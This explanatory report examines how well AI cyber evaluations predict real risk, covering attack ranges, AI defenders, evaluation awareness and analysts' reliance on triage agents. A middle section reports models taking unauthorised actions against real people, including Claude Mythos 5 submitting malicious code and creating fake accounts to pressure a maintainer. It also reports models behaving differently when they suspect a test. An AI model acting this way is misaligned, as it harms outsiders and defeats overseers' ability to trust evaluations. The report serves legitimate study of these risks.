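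Safeguards also protect a company only from attackers who use a model that has them. In November 2026, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely attributed the attackers' lower costs to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's monitoring. Zero Energy still shows that a model with this ability exists and that somebody with unrestricted access to the model could use it.

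The range had automated security software but no security team to investigate alerts or respond. This makes the result too pessimistic for a company whose security team works around the clock, but not for one without security staff. Many companies are in between. If their analysts work from nine to five, nobody watches the network for 16 hours each night, slightly longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. AISI's result is evidence that the automated controls in this range didn't stop the models, but not that a security team would fail to notice them.

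A mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a further advantage by letting them reach protected internal services directly, when AISI had meant them to break into the company's outer machines first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started as attackers already inside the network, though without login details. The result is therefore poor evidence of whether models can break in from the internet. Suppose a company estimates that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting inside its network this year. Even if a model always takes over the rest of the network once inside, the chance of a full takeover is still only 10%.

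The remaining claim is still serious, because attackers often get inside networks, for example when an employee opens a malicious attachment. Real companies also misconfigure their routers. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should show how much the error helped.

Other conditions push the estimate in different directions.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely error if a company applies the result to itself |
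|---|---|
| AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details | Too high for a company that uses them |
| The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Too high for a company that installs updates quickly |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Could be either, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Too low, because real attackers can look things up and download tools |
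| No person guided the models | Too low for a skilled attacker who works with one |

AISI has good reasons to restrict internet access. In an earlier evaluation, its agents used the internet to act against real people and systems outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls that followed. Internet access can also invalidate a test on a range, because a model may find a published solution instead of working one out.

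AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of what the models can do, since better tools or a larger budget could improve on 12 out of 12 only by making the attacks faster or extending them to harder networks. But the results don't set a floor for a company's risk, because a company with a good security team, recent updates and no intruder inside its network could face a much lower chance of a takeover than the range suggests.

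### How the NCSC interpreted the result

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as AISI's results. The agency writes in the summary that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called the result a significant step up and told organisations to reassess their risk. The agency wants them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours.

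That advice is sensible, but Zero Energy isn't the best evidence for all of it. Because of the setup error, the models never had to get through the internet-facing systems, so the test can't show how much a company gains by having fewer of them. The missing updates make the advice about speed more relevant, although AISI did not test whether the models would fail on an updated copy of the range.

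For many organisations, the real attacks that the NCSC described in November are better evidence than simulated ones. According to Martin's report, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. A company that still has familiar weaknesses should worry about these attacks now, whatever happened in the range. Zero Energy is more useful to a company that has already fixed those weaknesses and believed that this was enough.

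One simulated network is also a narrow basis for a conclusion about "all organisations". The NCSC has other evidence, including reports of real incidents, but it helped review the range's design, so its response is not an independent check on AISI's work. To estimate expected harm from an attacker's ability, a company also needs the probability that anyone will attack it, which neither the range nor the response provides.

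### What changes when somebody defends the network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested an AI attacker against active defenders, which AISI's ranges lacked. They first let the attacker work on undefended networks, then repeated some of the attacks with AI defenders that could strengthen machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

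The attacker's reported success ranged from 41 to 100% without defenders and from 0 to 55% with them, but the two ranges cover different sets of scenarios. The 41% is its total across eight scenarios on one platform, where it captured 67 of 164 flags. The direct comparisons include two scenarios from that platform, and the attacker had captured every flag in both when there was no defender. Comparing the same scenario with and without a defender is more informative than comparing the ranges.

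| Scenario | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Network of 6 machines | 100% of flags | 0% |
| Network of 30 machines | 100% of flags | 0% |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines | 0 machines |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 of 13 machines |

The last figure follows from the paper's statement that 45% fewer machines fell. The 55% is probably the 6 machines that fell with a defender as a share of the 11 that fell without one. Those 6 are about 46% of all 13 machines. The defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three in this exercise, which could be as valuable to a company as saving some of the machines, because it gives people time to react.

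The results for the first two networks come from the most effective of three ways of deploying the defenders: a single defender at a point the attacker probably had to pass, a separate defender on every machine, or one defender with full control of all the machines. A company that could afford only the weakest arrangement shouldn't expect the same protection.

Part of the defenders' success may have come from preparation rather than from catching the attacker. On the platform with 6- and 30-machine networks, each session lasted 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15 minutes to strengthen the machines. If a defender repairs the main weakness in that time, the attacker spends most of the hour on a different, harder network. Researchers could separate the two effects by letting one defender make repairs and then leave, and allowing another only to watch and respond.

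### Whether an AI defender can stand in for a security team

An AI defender can start work within seconds at any hour and change settings on 30 machines at once, while human analysts may be asleep or busy with harmless alerts. If a company's team is slow, an experiment with an AI defender will overstate how well the company would resist the same attack.

Organisations also have to consider the disruption that their own defences can cause. A hospital, for example, can't switch off its patient records because someone has logged in from an unusual place. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured success in captured flags and compromised machines, neither of which includes disruption to the organisation's work. A defender that shut down every machine would score perfectly on those measures, even though doing so in a real company would cause the kind of harm that a risk assessment is supposed to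 prevent.

Companies are also unlikely to give an AI defender full control of every machine. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon expected AI-assisted attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace. Attackers don't care if their model accidentally breaks a company's payroll system, but the company does. Experiments that give both sides equal freedom therefore probably make defence look easier than it is.

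The company exercise shows that detection time alone can be a misleading measure of a defence. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 and removed malicious software that the larger model had left in place. But alias2-mini failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

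Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will remain useful for longer than undefended ones, because the attacker and the defender improve together. This helps when comparing models, but it also means that the score measures one side's strength relative to the other's. Suppose the attacker succeeds in 40% of runs this year and again next year, when both sides use better models. The danger hasn't changed for a company that upgrades its defender, but it has probably risen for one that still relies on this year's defender.

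These experiments show that results from an undefended range can greatly overstate an attacker's chances against a defended network, but they can't be used to work out how much a company should reduce its estimate. To measure that, researchers would need human security teams in the range, simulated employees who trigger harmless alerts, and a penalty for interrupting the business.

### Different kinds of realism

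*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making the software in the range more realistic. The benchmark includes 15 real web applications with 110 weaknesses, some previously unknown and some that the researchers added, and 8 imitation company networks with 156 internal machines. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier tests that identified the vulnerable service for the model or used small networks with a fixed attack route.

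AgentCyberRange also added defences to some of its networks, including antivirus software, decoy machines that reveal an intruder, and an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. These defences make it more realistic in this respect than Zero Energy, which had nobody to react. Zero Energy is more realistic in another way, because security experts designed the whole network to resist attack.

GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software did best of the six AI systems in the study, completing 16.1% of web tasks and 31.7% of tasks inside company networks. These scores rose to 33.0% and 46.3% when the researchers gave it more specific hints, so a large part of the difficulty was finding the weaknesses. The systems also set off decoys and left signs that could have warned a defender.

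GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, a single long attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. This rate is not directly comparable to the 31.7%, even though the two are close, because 31.7% is the share of many separate tasks completed. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so neither figure is a good estimate of what attackers could do with the best current ones.

Liu and colleagues published their benchmark, so other researchers can repeat the tests and look for mistakes. But future models may train on it, and a company would then find it hard to tell whether a model scored higher because it was a more dangerous attacker or because it had seen the test in training. AISI keeps tighter control of its ranges, which reduces this problem but makes outsiders rely more on AISI's own account of the test conditions.

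FrontierCyber, from the AI security company Irregular, combines longer scenarios with short challenges that test separate skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. However, it did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which have the strongest protection.

This seems at first to conflict with AISI's finding that the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The difference matters because OpenAI uses "hardened" in its definition of Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating.

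Both findings can be true if the two organisations set different standards for a hardened target. Zero Energy had many good protections, but it also had a faulty router, missing updates and some Windows protections switched off. The organisations may also have given the model different amounts of time. A company that describes its network as hardened should therefore compare its actual protections with those in each test before deciding which result applies to it.

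Irregular's short challenges give another reason to be careful about the missing security team in Zero Energy.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 11 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The two models were about equally good at evading detection, so Astra's advantage probably came from other skills. Against a company with an alert security team, the increase in danger from Sol to Astra may therefore be smaller than these results suggest.

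## Whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test

Even a realistic simulated network can give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is in a simulation, and this applies to defensive tests too. For example, a model triaging alerts might notice that the employees have names like "user01" and "user02" and infer that this is an exercise. Because exercises usually contain an attack, it may escalate an alert that it would have closed in a real company. Its score would then reflect its behaviour in tests rather than in real companies.

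A model that reaches the goal in Zero Energy can defeat that network, whether it believed the network was real or simulated. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back. Recognising a test is most likely to distort results about what a model will choose to do, such as whether it follows its instructions when nobody is watching.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

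A model can recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) without mentioning it, and a model that mentions the test can still behave as it otherwise would. Recognition makes test results a poor guide to real work only if it changes the model's behaviour, but mentions of a test are much easier to count than changes in behaviour.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared recognition with mentions in six open models. They first gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair saying the model was talking to a real user and the other saying it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the numbers the model computed internally as it read the prompts, and used the average difference within the pairs as a signal of recognition.

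The signal also separated real users' chats from questions in an honesty benchmark better than chance. Given a random chat and a random benchmark question, it ranked the question as more test-like over 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing, when measured at the point in the model's processing where it worked best. Chats and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

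The models rarely mentioned being tested. Each wrote 3,000 answers to the benchmark questions, and a judging model found no sign of awareness in 94 to 99.8% of them. The internal signal also correlated only weakly with whether an answer mentioned a test (below 0.19 in every model). An evaluator who only counts mentions could therefore miss most cases where a model recognises a test.

When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal in some of the models, those models' average score for stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the signal can affect what a model says about being tested, possibly without changing its decisions. The six models are also small by current standards, and Heidari and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chaudhary and colleagues in which evaluation awareness appeared to increase with model size.

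### The July 2026 incident and its replays

In July 2026, AISI ran one capture-the-flag challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access.

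In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target uses. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have attacked because it thought no real person would suffer. If so, clear evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

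On long tasks, software regularly replaces a model's record of its earlier work with a summary, because the full record would be too long for the model to process. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The model then continued from the edited summary. A simulator with no internet access produced the results of the model's actions, so the replays could not harm anyone.

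The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications. In separate conversations, they also asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but the clarifications did not lower its attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay, counting preparation for further steps as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

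These results make it unlikely that Mythos 5 attacked in July only because it mistook a real person for a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to complete a task shapes the conclusions. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In some answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model that June. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

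The replays were also simulations, so Mythos 5 may have kept attacking because it recognised this and disbelieved the clarifications. Its answers about harming a real person are evidence against that explanation, but they came from separate conversations. A direct instruction had a large effect, so a company that wants a model to leave certain systems alone should say so explicitly rather than rely on the model to infer this from signs that the systems are real.

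### Why the newer models' results are hard to interpret

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, each offering a chance to attack someone outside the task. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its written reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
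|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |

Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have learned to behave better, or they may have become better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

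Two models with the same attack rate in tests can have very different rates in real work if one of them behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose both attack in 6% of test runs. The first attacks at that rate whether or not it suspects a test. The second suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 60% of the others. In real work, where neither suspects a test, the first would still attack 6% of the time and the second would attack 60% of the time.

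Looking only at runs in which the model expressed no suspicion may not separate the effect of recognising a test from other causes of the model's behaviour. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and the runs without expressed suspicion may also be the ones with the fewest chances to attack.

A model that believes the targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in a real organisation, so the test would overstate the danger. The test would understate the danger if the model attacked less because it thought someone was checking its conduct. Both beliefs can arise in the same scenario, so an evaluator who records only that the model recognised the test would not know which way to correct the score.

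Low attack rates can also have causes unrelated to test awareness. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles when it did not complete an attack, so its 0% attack rate is weak evidence that it would refrain if an attack were easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, and its attack rate might have been higher if it had been able to continue.

### Using simulations to predict what GPT-6 Astra will do

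The 100 challenges came from an earlier AISI study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which used them to judge whether the model might carry out such attacks in real use. The model faced a difficult challenge on which earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access by accident. Another model simulated the result of every command.

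Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Souly and colleagues conclude that Astra may attempt actions that cause real harm, and may do so more than earlier OpenAI models. They add that OpenAI's safeguards, which they had switched off, would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

They also accept that Astra may have attacked partly because it recognised the simulation, and that they can't tell how much this contributed to its higher rate. They give three reasons for concern anyway. Astra sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its evidence for a simulation was false. For example, it called a string fake for being 63 characters long, but the string had the correct 64. The attacks also broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets were real.

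The attacks on targets that Astra thought were probably real are the best evidence about real use. The rule-breaking is still a failure to follow instructions, but weaker evidence, because a model might break a rule in what it thinks is a game and obey the same rule in real use.

The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out attacks, so the 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs, but took unauthorised action of any kind in only 21% of its real runs in July. The real runs all used one challenge, so this rough comparison does little to explain why the rates differ, but it is a good reason not to treat a simulated rate as a forecast.

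Even the ranking of models depends on the test. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, whereas AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results may be correct, because the two sets of tests cover different behaviour. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

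Human supervision could make a large difference in a real company. On the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing, it asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. A human supervisor could have refused, but the reply was always an automated message telling Astra to continue using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced the most serious attacks on these scenarios from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

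### How evaluators measure and reduce the problem

One approach is to rate scenarios for realism before using them. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) had a model check whether each situation could plausibly arise in real use, and they banned words such as "test" and "benchmark" from the prompts. Across the 11 models they tested, rates of behaviour such as deception ranged from 14.45% to 72.72%. Newer generations did much better, which Kumarage and colleagues suggest may be partly because they recognise tests. A scenario that passes the realism check can still be obvious as a test to the model being tested.

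Evaluators can also rebuild scenarios from real work, as AISI did when it based its replays on records of the incident. The records provide authentic details, but evaluators still have to invent what happens when the model does something new. Souly and colleagues gave their simulator tools for calculations it had been getting wrong, and had it redo a response when the tested model noticed a mistake. In 89% of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues later analysed, Astra's output nevertheless described results as fabricated. They left Astra out of their main replay results for a similar reason.

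Removing every clue is difficult even on real computers. In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out the identity of a human operator.

Stated suspicion is easy to count, but the count depends on the scoring rules. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) rates even "this might be a test" as moderate awareness, whereas Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable. The count also depends on whether researchers ask the model about the purpose of the task. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but identified one in 45% of its answers when asked. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

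Models sometimes express suspicion that they are in a simulation even when the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness when the company uses its models internally. A scenario in which a model expresses suspicion 1% of the time may therefore be about as convincing as real work, but one in which it does so 50% of the time clearly is not.

Mistaking real work for a test is also dangerous. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A company that runs exercises on its live network should avoid leaving old exercise instructions where a model will read them.

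Evaluators get the most direct evidence of changed behaviour by comparing what a model does in two versions of a scenario that differ only in how artificial they seem. The replays with and without clarifications come close to this design, but the clarifications also included a statement that a real person was at risk. A cleaner comparison would change only incidental details, such as machine names.

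### Whether the effect extends to risk ratings and triage

The experiments by Järviniemi, Souly, Heidari and their colleagues did not measure whether recognising a test changes a model's supplier ratings or alert verdicts. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence on how far their findings extend beyond security challenges. It would be a mistake to apply their attack rates to defensive work, where a model usually has no forbidden shortcut to take.

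Defensive judgements could still change for other reasons. A model that recognises a triage exercise may expect more attacks than a real queue contains. One that recognises an invented supplier may assume the author left out details for brevity, and so ignore gaps it would question in a real questionnaire. Malacaria and Zhang's experiment with misleading plan names shows that irrelevant cues can affect defensive ratings, but it did not test cues that a scenario is artificial.

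A company could measure the effect by taking 100 of its own alerts that investigators have confirmed were harmless and copying each with obviously artificial names and addresses. If the model escalated 20 of the originals and 35 of the copies, tests with artificial details would overstate its false alarm rate on these alerts by 15 percentage points. The company should repeat each case several times, because a model's verdict can vary between runs. The new names should carry the same information as the old ones. If "payroll-server" became "machine-07", the model would lose a clue about what the machine does, and the company could not tell whether the verdict changed because of the missing clue or because the model had recognised a test.

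## How analysts use a model's verdict

Even if a model gives the same verdicts in a company as in a test, the company's error rate may differ because analysts often make the final decision. An analyst may accept the verdict, check it against the logs or ignore it. If the model wrongly calls an attack harmless, an analyst who reads the logs anyway may still catch it. If analysts have stopped paying attention to the model's warnings, even correct ones won't help.

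The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias causes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The opposite failure is disuse, in which people ignore a useful system, often because it has raised too many false alarms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A figure from aviation or medicine is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a SOC.

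### Microsoft's phishing trial

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, which means messages that try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, divided 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft into three groups:

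- the Control group (52 people) received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI;
- the Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and could read its explanations, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue;
- the Blind group (59) received the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious (20%). The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 (11.8%) malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so the researchers put two wrong verdicts in each queue, marking one malicious email "not malicious" and one harmless email "malicious". They also swapped the explanations, so a fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, came with the agent's explanation for a genuine one.

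As a result, four of the agent's five "malicious" verdicts and 19 of its 20 "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The researchers told the Aware group to expect roughly this accuracy.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group correct | Control group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 46% | 52% |
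| Malicious | Not malicious (wrong) | 54% | 83% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack email harmless, about 26 of the 56 analysts in the Aware group missed the attack (46%), compared with about 9 of 52 in the Control group (17%). Each analyst saw one such email. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The agent's advice still helped overall. Based on the percentages, the Aware group judged about 21 of the 25 emails correctly and the Control group about 17. Both groups caught roughly four of the five attacks, but the Aware group raised about three false alarms per queue and the Control group about seven. A company that counted only missed attacks would have seen almost no change, even though its analysts had become much worse at catching the attacks the agent missed.

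### Did the analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The Aware group was not significantly more likely than the Control group to call the flagged emails malicious, whether the agent was right or wrong. It also spent longer than the Control group on malicious emails (2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9) and less time on harmless ones (1.8 minutes compared with 2.4). The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes. The Aware group took about 51 minutes to finish the whole queue and the Control group about 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

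The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Each analyst saw only one false warning, so the trial could easily have missed a 20-point rise in how often analysts accepted false warnings. The order of the emails may also explain part of the extra time. The Aware group saw most of its malicious emails at the start, when people were still learning the task, while the Control group saw them throughout the queue. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group, so its times would help show how much the order mattered, but the paper does not report them separately for each type of email.

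The conclusion also applies only to warnings. Bono reports that analysts were less diligent about emails that the agent had called harmless, and attacks get through when that verdict is wrong. Because analysts may check a model's warnings more carefully than its harmless verdicts, a company should measure how carefully they check each.

Some of this deference was reasonable, because the analysts knew that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a formula for when to escalate an alert:

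minimum probability of an attack = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

The points in the trial implied that a missed attack was four times as bad as a false alarm, so an analyst should have called an email malicious only if it had at least a 20% chance of being malicious. An email that the agent had called harmless had about a 5% chance, so an analyst who saw nothing suspicious was right to accept the verdict. But if a missed attack costs a company 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the same email deserves a closer look. The trial therefore doesn't show how analysts would behave if a mistake could cost their employer millions.

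### Closing emails that nobody has read

Bono proposes that analysts skip the emails that the agent judges harmless. He calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol, and Microsoft's product already worked this way. He argues that analysts usually agree with these verdicts, so reading the emails takes time and adds little protection.

The trial's most impressive figure, 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute of analysts' time, depends on this protocol, which nobody in the trial worked under. The researchers calculated it by combining the analysts' decisions on flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest, assuming that the agent made no mistakes, as was the case on the original 93 emails. When they instead assumed the error rates used in the trial and that 20% of emails were malicious, the figure fell to 3.1. In both calculations, about 83% of the gain came from giving analysts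 fewer emails to read.

The paper also reports a 77% improvement in F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that analysts found with the share of their "malicious" decisions that were correct. The second share rose from 42% to 100%, but this was almost inevitable, because analysts can't raise a false alarm if they see only flagged emails and the agent never flags a harmless one.

With the trial's error rates, the protocol would have let more attacks through. The Aware group caught about 81% of attacks when it read every email, but would have caught only 70% if it had read just the flagged ones. Bono compares the 70% with the Control group's 79%, finds no statistically significant difference and concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because the reported figures are also compatible with a fall of about 15 percentage points.

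Analysts took much longer to find attacks among the other emails, though. They spent about 36 minutes per queue reading the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, and caught the one hidden attack about half the time. That is roughly 67 minutes of reading per attack found, compared with about 4 minutes for flagged emails. An hour of work is worthwhile if it prevents a serious breach, but a team with a long backlog may have better uses for the time.

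Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* describes a successor to the phishing agent that also handles identity and cloud alerts and resolves alerts autonomously. A phishing agent's accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on those other alerts. In a simulation, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) had a language model decide which alerts an analyst should see. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack. An attack can trigger several alerts, so one wrong closure doesn't always hide it, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the monitoring had detected had no alerts left in the analysts' queue.

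### How closely the trial resembled live work

Microsoft ran the trial on a product it sells and chose which results to emphasise. However, random assignment makes it much harder for a vendor to influence the differences between groups, and the paper includes the unfavourable result about wrong "not malicious" verdicts.

The participants were professionals judging real emails, but they worked through a survey website, using screenshots and files from a read-only folder. They had to choose one of two answers and couldn't go back. In a company, an analyst could ask the employee who reported the email whether they were expecting it. The pay also rewarded speed. The researchers paid between $35 and $85 for a good-faith attempt, based on each person's speed rank multiplied by their accuracy rank. Real analysts work under time pressure too, but few are paid less for taking the time to recheck a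 suspicious link.

The trial also took place in a single session. Over several months, analysts might learn which of the agent's verdicts to distrust, or they might stop checking them because the agent is nearly always right.

The invented mistakes may make human checking look more effective than it is. They were all on emails the real agent had judged correctly, and the Control group caught 83% of the attacks among them. The attacks the agent really misses may also be harder for people, in which case analysts would catch fewer of them even if they ignored the agent's verdict.

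There is less evidence from live work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafted verdicts in a working SOC. In seven cases, the assistant's draft said "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as harmless. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had mistaken background material about a piece of malware for evidence from the computer in question. In others, security software had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts saw no need to treat the case as an attack. The paper concludes that analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. However, no analyst overturned a "harmless" draft, either because the assistant made no such mistakes or because nobody noticed them.

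Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on models above hallucination (a model's invention of false information) as a concern. Most wanted to keep a person involved in decisions, yet many were keen to adopt the tools because of competitive pressure. These are opinions and don't measure how often analysts miss attacks. The paper suggests an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model.

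Simulated analysts are a poor substitute for such an experiment. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that misleading displays of a model's confidence increase missed attacks, but their "analysts" are fixed rules. One rule escalates an alert when the model's score is at least 0.5, and the rule for the misleading display requires 0.7. Given the same scores, the stricter rule can't catch any attack that the other misses, so the result mostly follows from the choice of thresholds.

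### From the model's errors to the team's

Suppose a model misses 3% of attacks, analysts working alone miss 10%, and analysts who see the model's verdict miss 30% of the attacks it labels harmless. The first two figures are close to those Begimher and colleagues gave for their agent and for human analysts. The third is invented, but the threefold increase is similar to the one in Microsoft's trial.

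Out of 1,000 attacks, the model flags 970 and labels 30 harmless. If analysts read every alert and catch every attack the model flags, they miss 30% of the remaining 30, which is 9 attacks, or 0.9% of all attacks. If they stop reading alerts the model labels harmless, they miss all 30, or 3%.

| How the team works | Flagged attacks missed (of 970) | Other attacks missed (of 30) | Team's miss rate |
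|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, unaffected by the verdict "harmless" | 0 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Reads everything, with automation bias | 0 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Reads only flagged alerts | 0 | 30 | 3% |
| Reads everything, but wrongly closes 10% of flagged attacks | 97 | 9 | 10.6% |

Automation bias triples the team's misses in this example, but having analysts read with that bias is still much better than not having them read at all. The assumption about flagged attacks matters far more. If analysts treat the model's warnings as sceptically as any other alert, and so close a tenth of the real attacks among them, the team does slightly worse than analysts working alone (last row). In Microsoft's trial, the Aware group rejected 12% of the agent's correct warnings.

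The example also assumes that the model misses few attacks. If analysts miss 30% of the attacks that the model calls harmless, then with a model that misses more than a third of attacks, the team misses more than the analysts would alone, even if they catch every attack it flags. The model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* closed 36 to 53% of the alerts that showed an attack, so it would be a bad choice for this team.

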